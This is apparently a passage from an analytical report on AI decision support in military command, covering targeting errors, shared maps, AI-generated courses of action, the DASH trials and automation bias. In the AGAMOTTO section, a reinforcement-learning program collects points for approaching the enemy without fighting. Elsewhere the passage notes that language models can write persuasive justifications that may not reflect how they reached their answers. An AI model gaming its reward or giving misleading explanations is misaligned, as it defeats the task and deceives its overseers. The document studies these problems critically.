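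Labels may not be enough, since Cohen's sources say that commanders bypassed warnings about old data. When a war begins, so many entries may carry warnings that the warnings no longer help anyone choose which to check. A stronger design would keep a building off the list of recommended targets until someone had checked it against recent images. A commander could override the block for a particular building by giving a reason, which the system would record. This would slow the first day of a campaign, when commanders most want speed. However, Albergotti's sources describe the Minab compound as a target that planners would have selected in advance, from a list compiled over decades. Staff can recheck buildings like that before a war starts, beginning with those closest to homes and schools.

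### Showing disagreement and spreading corrections

If the 2019 note and the target database had been linked, the software would have had two incompatible descriptions of one building. A system that always gave priority to the official database would have discarded the note, making the link useless. The display should have shown both descriptions with their dates and marked the entry as disputed until a named person settled it with evidence.

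Software can also look for disagreements that no analyst has reported. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could add a false school to protect a missile store, so a mismatch should prompt someone to examine the building but should not settle what it is. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and used AI more widely to verify intelligence. The benefit will depend partly on what the AI compares, because checking a target list against the database that produced the list will find very few errors.

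The commander's screen should highlight disagreements between sources when they could change a decision, such as those over whether a road is safe or whether a building is a school. Other disagreements, such as two drones placing the same truck 40 metres apart, should stay in the record.

Once somebody settles a dispute, the correction has to reach the people who relied on the old version. This is harder than updating the map, because by then one officer may have copied the item into a slide, another may have drafted an order from it, and an aircraft may be on its way. The system can use the "Used in" field to find these people. If a drone confirms a bomb on the short road, the system should alert everyone whose plan includes that road and ask whoever is directing the convoy to acknowledge the alert. If that person doesn't respond within a minute or two, the system should alert someone who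 can telephone the drivers.

Junior staff also need to be able to pass corrections upwards. The analyst who flagged the Minab site could record the observation, but doing so did not change the target entry. Anyone who can read an entry should be able to attach a challenge to it, even without permission to edit it, and the entry's owner should have to answer. Some challenges will be wrong and answering them will take time, so a busy headquarters could deal first with those that concern planned strikes or routes in use.

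Organisations can block corrections that the software would deliver. Cohen's sources say Central Command "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews with those involved in the Minab strike, although it could have helped commanders still attacking targets in Iran to avoid similar mistakes. They also say leaders held off ordering the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Investigators may have good reasons to keep testimony confidential, but they could still have told other planners straight away, without naming any witness, that the target database might list converted buildings as military sites.

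### When the links fail

A shared picture depends on radios and satellite links that an enemy will try to jam. These links also drop without jamming, as they did when soldiers tested NGC2. Each headquarters therefore needs its own copy of the data it uses most, and a display that shows when that copy last updated.

A shared map is dangerous when its information is out of date but it still looks normal. If a convoy's symbol freezes because no new reports are arriving, the duty officer may think the trucks have stopped. At 40 kilometres an hour, they could be four kilometres further on after six minutes without a report. The map can show this by stretching the symbol into a line covering every part of the road the trucks might have reached. The line gets longer until a new report arrives, so an officer can see at a glance how uncertain the convoy's position is.

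When a link is too weak to carry every message, the system should send short, urgent items before video, and corrections before routine updates. "Short road closed, possible bomb" takes a few dozen characters. If the data link fails completely, a radio operator can read it aloud, provided the staff have practised working that way and have the call signs on paper.

When a lost link is restored, the two ends may hold conflicting records. For example, a battalion may have marked the short road as closed while brigade headquarters marked it as open. If the software keeps only the later entry, it may erase the battalion's warning. It should show both entries, with the evidence for each, and keep the road marked as disputed until somebody decides. The convoy's commander also needs an order in advance for what to do without contact, such as taking the long road if no message arrives before the turn-off.

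### NATO's exercises and the limits on sharing

Sharing a picture is harder when the people using it come from different countries. All 32 NATO members have access to the alliance's version of Maven, which Forces News describes as a way of sharing information in one system. In November 2026 Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven team, went to Oxford Brookes University to lead what the outlet calls a first-of-its-kind AI wargaming experiment for the alliance. Forces News does not report whether the experiment used Maven, and it gives no measurements from it. Access figures and officers' enthusiasm cannot show whether staffs from different nations understood the situation better or made better decisions.

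The organisers of an exercise could measure this fairly directly by putting a false report into one nation's feed, correcting it an hour later, and recording when each headquarters that had used the report changed its plan. They could also score shared awareness among officers from different nations.

Allies who log in to the same system do not all get the same data. Governments commonly restrict which countries may see a piece of intelligence, and the country that supplied it usually controls whether others may pass it on. Two officers at neighbouring desks may therefore see different items on their maps of the same stretch of road. If one of them wants to take the long road because of a restricted report, that officer may be unable to explain the choice.

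A country may also share a conclusion but remove its source. This protects an informant or a secret sensor, but it leaves out the source label that fusion depends on. If three countries each pass NATO the same intercepted call with its origin removed, the software may count it as three independent reports. The countries could attach a coded identifier that lets the software recognise a common source without revealing what it is. They would have to agree on how to issue the codes, and some would worry about what an ally could infer from seeing the same code repeatedly.

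A similar code could help with hidden items. An officer's map might show that there is a restricted report about the short road and whom to ask about it. Sometimes even that would reveal too much, for example if an ally could learn from it where a country had agents. In those cases, someone with access to the report has to remain responsible for warning the others in time.

Barriers to sharing information also exist within a single country's forces. Cohen's sources say that during the Iran war the Pentagon and Central Command restricted basic planning details that the US services had previously shared widely to coordinate operations. One source complained that such separation prevents the services from covering "each other's weaknesses". Software cannot share information that people have decided to withhold, so designers need to find out who may see each item before they promise a common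 picture.

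## Generating and comparing courses of action

Once a headquarters knows where the trucks are and which roads have been scanned, it still has to decide what to do next. Staffs normally work out courses of action by hand, but software can now draft them almost immediately, and the Pentagon has begun to adopt it. The U.S. Department of War promises that Agent Network, announced in June 2026, will turn intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds". When drafting takes seconds, most of the remaining work is checking the options and choosing between them.

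### What goes in

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which a planning program works from the mission, the available forces, the terrain, the constraints and an estimate of what the enemy will do. For the convoy, these inputs would include the three-hour deadline, the trucks and the drone, the two roads and any weight limit on the bridge.

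The estimate of the enemy is the weakest of these inputs. Park and colleagues warn that manoeuvre plans may fail if they are built on a wrong prediction of the enemy's plan. If a program generates 50 convoy plans from one wrong assumption about where the ambush will be, all 50 have the same flaw.

### Search, language models and reinforcement learning

A search program tries many plans and keeps improving the good ones. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues built one at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to position a mechanised battalion against an advancing enemy (*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, 2025). With 16 platoons and 14 possible areas, there are 14¹⁶, or about two billion billion, arrangements. The program simulates 256 varied arrangements, then makes new ones by moving a platoon or combining two good arrangements, simulates those,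 and keeps the best 256. With ten platoons, it needs to simulate about 4,500 arrangements, which takes under eight minutes.

A language model can write a plan from a description of the situation. It handles orders in ordinary prose well, but is less reliable with distances, weapon ranges and ammunition. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the job between several language-model agents. One explores routes, one assesses the situation and one coordinates the plan, and a further check tests whether the plan breaks any limits. Against a simple simulated opponent, this system had a success rate of 86 percent, compared with 72 percent for a single model.

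Language models can also turn a user's stated strategy into limits on a search for plans. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) tested this with the board game Risk. The 18 participants judged the resulting plans closer to their strategy than plans from systems that ignored or opposed it, which is a weak comparison.

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with more or less random actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. It can find plans that nobody had thought of, but it needs a great many attempts and a points system that rewards the right thing.

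### How a simulation scores a plan

The Swedish simulator moves both sides along the roads. When they meet, it looks up the likely losses in US Army tables. It then gives each plan a score, and lower is better:

Score = enemy strength left + (0.2 × own losses) − (0.1 × enemy losses)

A strength of 1.0 is a full armoured battalion. The weights reflect a military judgement. Destroying enemy strength both lowers the first term and raises the last, so each unit destroyed raises the score by 1.1, while each unit of own strength lost lowers it by 0.2. The formula therefore favours losing up to 5.5 units of own strength to destroy one of the enemy's. That may suit a defence that must hold whatever its losses, but a commander who needs the battalion again tomorrow would want different weights. The screen should show how much of its own strength the program would trade for one unit of the enemy's,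 and let the commander change that ratio.

A score also depends on the simulated enemy. In the Swedish program, the enemy follows fixed routes however the battle goes, and the simulation leaves out terrain and weather. Huang and colleagues tested plans written by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro against three opponents. In the easier scenario, the plans succeeded 100 percent of the time against an opponent run by another language model, 59 percent against a simple opponent and 48 percent against one trained to predict where important units would go. A commander who sees a success rate needs to know which opponent the plan was tested against.

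Simulating a plan is still a better test than reading it. Huang and colleagues had human experts, a language model and the simulator rank seven plans. The experts' and simulator's rankings differed only in the order of the top two. The language model, which worked from the text of the plans, ranked one plan fourth that the others ranked sixth, because the plan read sensibly but led aircraft into heavy fire. Seven plans is a small sample, and the simulator is only a model of combat.

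### AGAMOTTO and goals that are hard to score

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype meant to bring simulation and plan generation to small units through NGC2. The prototype takes positions and routes from the mapping app that soldiers already carry and recreates them in a simulator. In the first tests, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village at the Army's desert training centre. Corbett allowed six hours for an answer, roughly the planning time a small unit has, and used one desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

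The learning program earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and lost similar amounts for its own casualties. It also earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. In four of the five versions that Corbett tried, the squad killed nobody, even though training finished within the six hours and the scores levelled off, which normally suggests that a program has learned its task. The highest-scoring version averaged 8.66 points per run without any kills. The only version that killed enemies averaged 2.04, though it used a slightly different points system.

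Corbett thinks the program settled too early on a mediocre approach. The scoring may have encouraged this. An attempt could last 5,000 steps, so a squad that kept getting closer could collect up to 10 points without fighting. Killing ten enemy soldiers and finishing off their squad was worth 9.5 points and meant risking casualties. If a goal as simple as "destroy that squad" is this easy to misstate in points, "keep the battalion supplied without alarming the town" will be much harder to score correctly.

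The paper concludes that pure reinforcement learning is probably unsuitable for plans needed within hours. Corbett proposes giving the program the leader's plan as a starting example, but has not tested this. AGAMOTTO's other mode plays the leader's plan in the simulator, and early tests show that this works for one squad. It can estimate travel times and the distances at which shooting might start, although the simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings or send scouts ahead.

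Playing back a plan may suit officers better than receiving a list of new ones, because it resembles the way experienced people test a plan in Klein's model. Corbett has not yet measured whether either mode saves leaders time or mental effort, but a study of this is planned with soldiers using the system in person.

### The three DASH trials of 2025

The US Air Force has compared machine-generated options with human ones in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each event, software teams built tools alongside military operators and tested the tools in simulated battles.

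| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI, or AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and allowed | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
| DASH 3, September | Build courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable (best tool) |

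In DASH 1, US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without help, then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone. Practice on the first scenario explains some of the gain, but probably not a sevenfold increase in decision speed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that the Air Force called the results an "initial analysis" and put machine errors "on par with human error". If that refers to the error rate, the threefold increase in valid solutions came with about the same increase in invalid ones.

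Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how many more options the AI tools produced than human teams. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports 30 times as many, with similar accuracy. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the trial, gave more modest figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: ten options from the tools and three from the human teams. The two accounts may count different things, for example the total output of the fastest tools and the options in a typical case.

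Claude also said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He blamed such errors partly on the two-week schedule. The Department of War reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Such a fault is quick to fix once somebody finds it, but until then it can cause the same error in hundreds of proposals.

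Six companies and a military team built tools for DASH 3, and operators came from the US, Canada and Britain. Problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley gives the 97 and 48 percent figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

### Was DASH 3 a fair comparison?

The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The published accounts do not name the judges, describe their scoring rules or establish whether the judges knew which plans came from people. They also omit how many plans the percentages cover.

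"Viable and tactically valid" is a fairly low standard. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains it as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. By that standard, sending the ammunition trucks down the unscanned road is viable if they have enough fuel and the bridge will hold them.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways. The 97 percent figure is the best tool's result, while the human figure describes typical performance. The company that made that tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written material so that its program could use them, and the time of under a minute excludes that work. The human participants had an hour and were under pressure to answer immediately, on problems that the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside their usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman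 with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

On the other hand, both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and neither had seen the scenario before. Real crews do face unfamiliar problems when tired and hurried. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, observed that people forgot or misremembered the figures while the computer did not. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can combine well-prepared data under stated limits faster and more reliably than a stressed crew, but it provides little evidence about how software would perform on real, uncleaned data.

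It also does not settle whether the tools had learned to allow for clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand.

The trial also timed drafts rather than finished plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions". A viable plan can still need more work, and the Air Force has not published how long people took to finish the drafts. Breaking Defense also reports that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

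The largest gap in the evidence concerns mental load. The Air Force's human-performance researchers collected workload data in DASH 2, but the official account of it and the accounts of DASH 3 give no figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial and quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as concluding that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources", but it gives no workload scores to support the claim. Ohlund now wants to give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be more realistic but would make "viable" an even less adequate score.

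### How long checking takes

In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need about two and a half hours to check one company's solutions to a single problem, and about 50 hours to check them for all 20.

| Proposals an officer checks | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|
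| 3 | 1.5 minutes |
| 10 | 5 minutes |
| 32 | 16 minutes |
| 300 | 2.5 hours |

The crews in DASH 2 took 16 minutes to produce their own three options. At 30 seconds per proposal, an officer who reads more than about 32 machine proposals has used up the time saved. Thirty seconds is optimistic, because an officer has to know both the sensor and the forecast to notice that an infrared weapon won't work under today's clouds.

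Software should do the routine part of this checking. It can reject any plan that needs more fuel than is available or breaks a weight limit before an officer sees it. It can just as easily reject a plan that uses an infrared weapon under cloud, once somebody has written the rule. People then have to look for errors that no rule covers. Even if 97 percent of plans are viable, a shortlist of ten will contain at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time, assuming errors occur independently.

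Headquarters may be tempted to cut staff because software drafts the plans. Richards and Arrington favour shrinking the part of a staff that produces information while largely keeping the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They also warn that a small staff may cope badly when a network fails or a section chief is lost. Cuts may also remove the officers with enough experience to see what is wrong with a draft.

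### Answers with and without reasons

A written justification makes a proposal easier to check but slower to produce, especially on the small computers that a headquarters may have to use when cut off from a network. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested offline language models against four Brazilian Air Force image analysts. The task was to answer ten multiple-choice questions using a technical manual, which tests looking up doctrine rather than planning.

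Three analysts scored 10 and one scored 8, taking 26.5 minutes on average. The best-balanced model, which ran on a laptop, also scored 8. It took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, but 20.3 minutes when it also had to justify its answers in two to four lines. The analyst who scored 8 took 15 minutes. A smaller model got 7 answers right in half a minute without justifications, but only 5 when it had to justify its answers.

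The analysts also wrote a target report by hand and rated the workload at 4.2 out of 7 on an unweighted NASA-TLX, with mental demand at 6.0. Dantas and colleagues think the system could reduce this workload, but no analyst has yet done the task with its help. They have designed that comparison as the next stage. Their timings suggest that a planner should first generate options without justifications, discard most of them automatically, and write reasons only for the few that reach an officer.

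### Ranking, grouping and short lists

In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine commanders seeing plans as annotated maps or trees of possible outcomes, with estimates of success and uncertainty. Users could sketch changes, state limits or highlight part of a plan and say "fix that". In one of the paper's fictional scenes, a major receives three options ranked by expected success and studies only the first two, because they score much higher. This is sensible when time is short, but it means the major rules out the third plan on its score alone.

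A single number can also fail to show how risky a course of action is. Suppose the short road takes the convoy 45 minutes from the turn-off and the long road takes two and a quarter hours.

| Plan | Arrival, from now | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short road | 1 h 5 min | No bomb on a road that nobody has scanned today |
| Take the long road | 2 h 35 min | The town being as clear as it was this morning |
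| Halt for a drone scan, then choose | 1 h 45 min if clear, 3 h 15 min if not | Getting the drone, and the drone being able to see a buried bomb |

If the scan is equally likely to find the road clear or blocked, halting gives an average arrival time of two and a half hours, so a program that ranks plans by average arrival time puts halting ahead of the long road. Yet half the time the trucks would arrive after the battalion had begun to run short, which the long road avoids if all goes well. The program ranks the short road first because it has an exact travel time but no good estimate for the bomb. The screen should show each plan's spread of outcomes against the three-hour deadline, along with what the plan depends on.

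Ranking alone also tends to fill the top of a list with near copies. The ten fastest convoy plans might all use the short road, with slightly different gaps between trucks. Schubert and colleagues point out that such similarity limits a decision-maker's ability to compare and choose, and that a decision-maker offered a single plan can only accept or reject it. Their program groups plans with similar platoon movements and scores, then shows the ten best groups on a map. In a test with seven platoons, it formed 51 groups, only two of which contained a plan that stopped the enemy. The grouping shows a commander that there are very few ways to win, which a list of 50 winning plans from those two groups would not.

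However, the map colours each group of plans by its best one, so a group can look safe even if most of its plans lose. If one platoon arrives late or stops in the wrong place, the commander may end up with one of the losing plans. The display should therefore also show each group's worst and typical results. The map also labels groups with averages that a commander cannot use as orders, such as 4.57 infantry platoons in one area.

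Plans that look different on a map may still fail for the same reason. Two routes may rely on the same drone, or both may assume that the enemy has not moved since yesterday's report. Designers could group plans by their main assumptions as well as by their routes, and reserve a place on the short list for the best plan that does not share the top-ranked plan's main assumption. Limiting the list to three or four plans keeps checking manageable, but officers should be able to see how many others the software left out and search them, for example for a plan that works without the drone.

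### Anchoring on the first plan

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one meets. Nguyen praised the DASH 3 tools for providing "a solid starting point to build from", but people also anchor on starting points. An officer who starts with a polished plan for the short road may spend the next ten minutes improving the spacing of the trucks without asking whether the trucks should take that road. This differs from automation bias because the officer checks and changes the plan, but only within its assumptions. The published DASH results do not show how far operators moved from the first draft.

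Asking people to examine the premises of an AI's plan may help them evaluate it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people using AI for writing tasks. The prompts changed how people evaluated the plan, without necessarily imposing an excessive mental burden. They have not been tested in situations like that of a duty officer with twenty minutes to redirect a convoy.

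Officers could also write down their own plan, even in one line, before the software shows any. This takes perhaps a minute and gives them something to compare the machine's plan with. Corbett's idea of training from the leader's plan would also begin with human thinking, but it could cause another form of anchoring, since the machine's suggestions may resemble what the leader already had in mind. The software could avoid this by producing one option without seeing the leader's plan. Where several plans score about equally, it could also vary which one appears first, so that a trivial difference in score doesn't decide which plan the officer reads first.

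## Explaining advice and preventing over-reliance

When decision-support software recommends a route for an ammunition convoy, the duty officer can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Designers often try to achieve this by making the system explain its recommendations. Explanations have helped in some experiments, but they can also make bad advice more convincing.

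### Chen's transparency model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed a widely used model of what a system should show its user. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* sets out the model's three levels, which resemble Endsley's three levels of situational awareness.

| Level | What the display shows | Convoy example |
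|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current actions and plans | Recommends the short road |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Saves an hour and a half; the last scan found no obstacles |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | Trucks arrive in 1 h 5 min |

The display should also show how uncertain the system is, especially about its predictions. The arrival time might be out by ten minutes, so the display can show it as a range. For the chance of a bomb, "No estimate: last scan yesterday, 16:20" would be more accurate than any percentage, and the officer would know to ask for a new scan.

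How much a display can explain depends on the user's situation. Chen's team also worked on the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad. *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) describes the robot's display, which uses icons to show its plan, the main reason for it and the predicted outcome. A soldier on patrol has no time to read a paragraph but can take in three icons at a glance.

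*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) was an early test of the model. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. The recommended plan was sometimes the worse one. One version of the display showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third included both, plus projected outcomes and uncertainty. With more information, participants were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

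These results are encouraging, but there are few studies like this. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence department's research arm, found five that varied the level of transparency. Mercado and colleagues added projected outcomes and uncertainty at the same time, so their experiment cannot show which of the two helped. The rise in trust is not a benefit in itself, because a display that made people trust every recommendation would also raise trust.

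### When an explanation is too convincing

Suppose the screen reads, "The short road is recommended because the latest scan found no obstacles and the route saves 90 minutes." The explanation is accurate, and the officer agrees with it and sends the trucks. But the latest scan is a day old, and the explanation leaves out the patrol's note about digging. People reading an explanation tend to ask whether it makes sense, which is much easier than asking what it omits.

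An explanation helps catch errors only if it would look different when the advice was wrong. Language models can argue as fluently for a bad plan as for a good one, and the reasons they give may not describe how they reached their answer. In the Brazilian Air Force test of offline models, one small model got fewer questions right when it had to justify its answers, but an officer reading those justifications might well have trusted it more.

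*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got people to examine the advice and verify it independently. For the convoy, that means linking "no obstacles" to the scan, showing when the scan was taken, and listing the patrol's note as evidence against the recommendation. The display could also state what would change the advice, for example "Recommends the long road if the digging is recent", so that the officer knows which fact to check.

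### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as a recommendation to use a mined road, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the officer may not ask whether a road is mined because the map shows no warning.

The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the system is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, where they write that the Aegis system correctly identified an airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry's findings were less clear-cut. Crew members had misread the system's data or had not looked at it, and these errors need a different remedy from disbelief.

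More reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who have never seen a system fail have little reason to check it. Designers still shouldn't prefer less reliable systems, because a more reliable one can let fewer errors through even if officers catch a smaller share of them. If a system makes ten errors in 100 recommendations and officers catch six, four get through. If a more reliable system makes one error in 100 and officers catch it only a fifth of the time, an average of 0.8 get through. But officers using the more reliable system will be less prepared for an error when it happens.

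### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot goes beyond decision support because it can fire automatically, but its crews, like users of decision support, had to decide whether to trust a machine's classification.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of the Army's reliance on the Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's internal efforts to improve its crews' vigilance after the shootdowns. The system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but the Patriot worked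 lower down, in crowded airspace where it was much easier to misidentify an aircraft. The Army was very pleased with the Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War and began to rely on automatic mode. Hawley urged caution in 1992 but "got nowhere".

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. It also reports that the battery was operating on its own because of a problem with its communications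 suite. The battery therefore had no identification signal from the aircraft to contradict the wrong classification, and less chance of being corrected by someone with better information.

The crew could still have drawn on what they knew about the war. "We ruled the skies in Iraq," Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Almost any aircraft overhead was therefore American or British. With so few real threats, even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms. A display could remind operators of this by showing the number of hostile aircraft seen in the area that week.

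After the Tornado was lost, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference later produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher available fired and destroyed the F-18.

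The second shootdown had more to do with confusion about the mode than with trust in the machine. The standby rule added a human check, but it relied on one person remembering, under pressure, what "ready" would do. A warning such as "Making launchers ready will fire at this track" would have given the director a level 3 prediction in Chen's terms. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and says that both crews did what they were trained to do. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively and for preparing crews poorly to supervise it. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish operators' errors from the organisation's. If standing procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error is the organisation's, and telling individual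 operators to be more sceptical will not correct it.

### What experiments find

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the wings. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with seven or ten seconds to look at each plane. Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

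People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from the algorithm. This rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they gain more. However, these figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure openness to AI advice, which is not quite the same as over-reliance.

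Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In rounds where people could see enough to check the algorithm, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

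This is some of the first direct evidence on automation bias in a military group, and it suggests that cadets are less prone to it than the public, though the reason is less clear. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest such training could work, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

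Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The 516 cadet trials behind it make up nearly all of the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include many in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

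Officers approving strikes have also shown some aversion to algorithms. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

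The abstract describes the added detail as prompting more thoughtful evaluation. But more approvals are an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified, and the same detail could make an officer more willing to approve a strike on an out-of-date target. Equal trust in people and software is calibrated only if they are equally reliable. In separate simulations involving lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may sometimes disregard AI information entirely. Its researchers observed participants' behaviour, which is more informative than a survey.

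Senior officers' stated opinions are also fairly cautious. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. Officers also placed more trust in systems that were not fully autonomous, did not kill people and followed international rules. In an article on this research for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko writes that service members question the merits of teaming people with machines. However, the survey measured attitudes towards systems described in a few lines, and an officer who reports moderate trust on a questionnaire may still approve everything a system proposes when tired.

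None of this rules out automation bias in war. Before the Minab strike, staff under wartime pressure reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the experiments lacked that pressure. Most operational software also shows its recommendation first, whereas the aircraft studies asked people to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it.

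There is less evidence about language models. The US Army has tried them in planning events and command exercises for several years, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe their true effect on thinking and decisions as "unexplored". Findings about aircraft labels may not apply to language models because a four-page plan, unlike a label, can be right about fuel and wrong about the enemy, and an officer may correct one error and miss another.

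### When checking makes decisions worse

An officer who checks a machine's advice can make decisions worse as well as better. Suppose the machine advises which of two roads to take and is right 90 percent of the time. Rejecting its advice always means taking the other road, so it fixes a wrong choice but also undoes a right one. Let c be the share of wrong advice that the officer rejects, and r the share of right advice that the officer rejects.

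Accuracy after review = 0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × c

This is higher than 0.9 only if c is more than nine times r, because there are nine good recommendations for every bad one.

| Wrong advice caught | Good advice rejected | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 96 |
| 60% | 5% | 91.5 |
| 60% | 10% | 87 |
| 90% | 10% | 90 |

If the software's advice is right 90 percent of the time, an officer who catches 60 percent of the errors but rejects 10 percent of the good recommendations makes the results worse. Even an officer who catches nearly every error must reject less than about 11 percent of the good advice to improve the results. This requirement gets stricter as the software improves. If the advice is right 97 percent of the time, the share of errors the officer catches must be more than 32 times the share of good advice the officer rejects.

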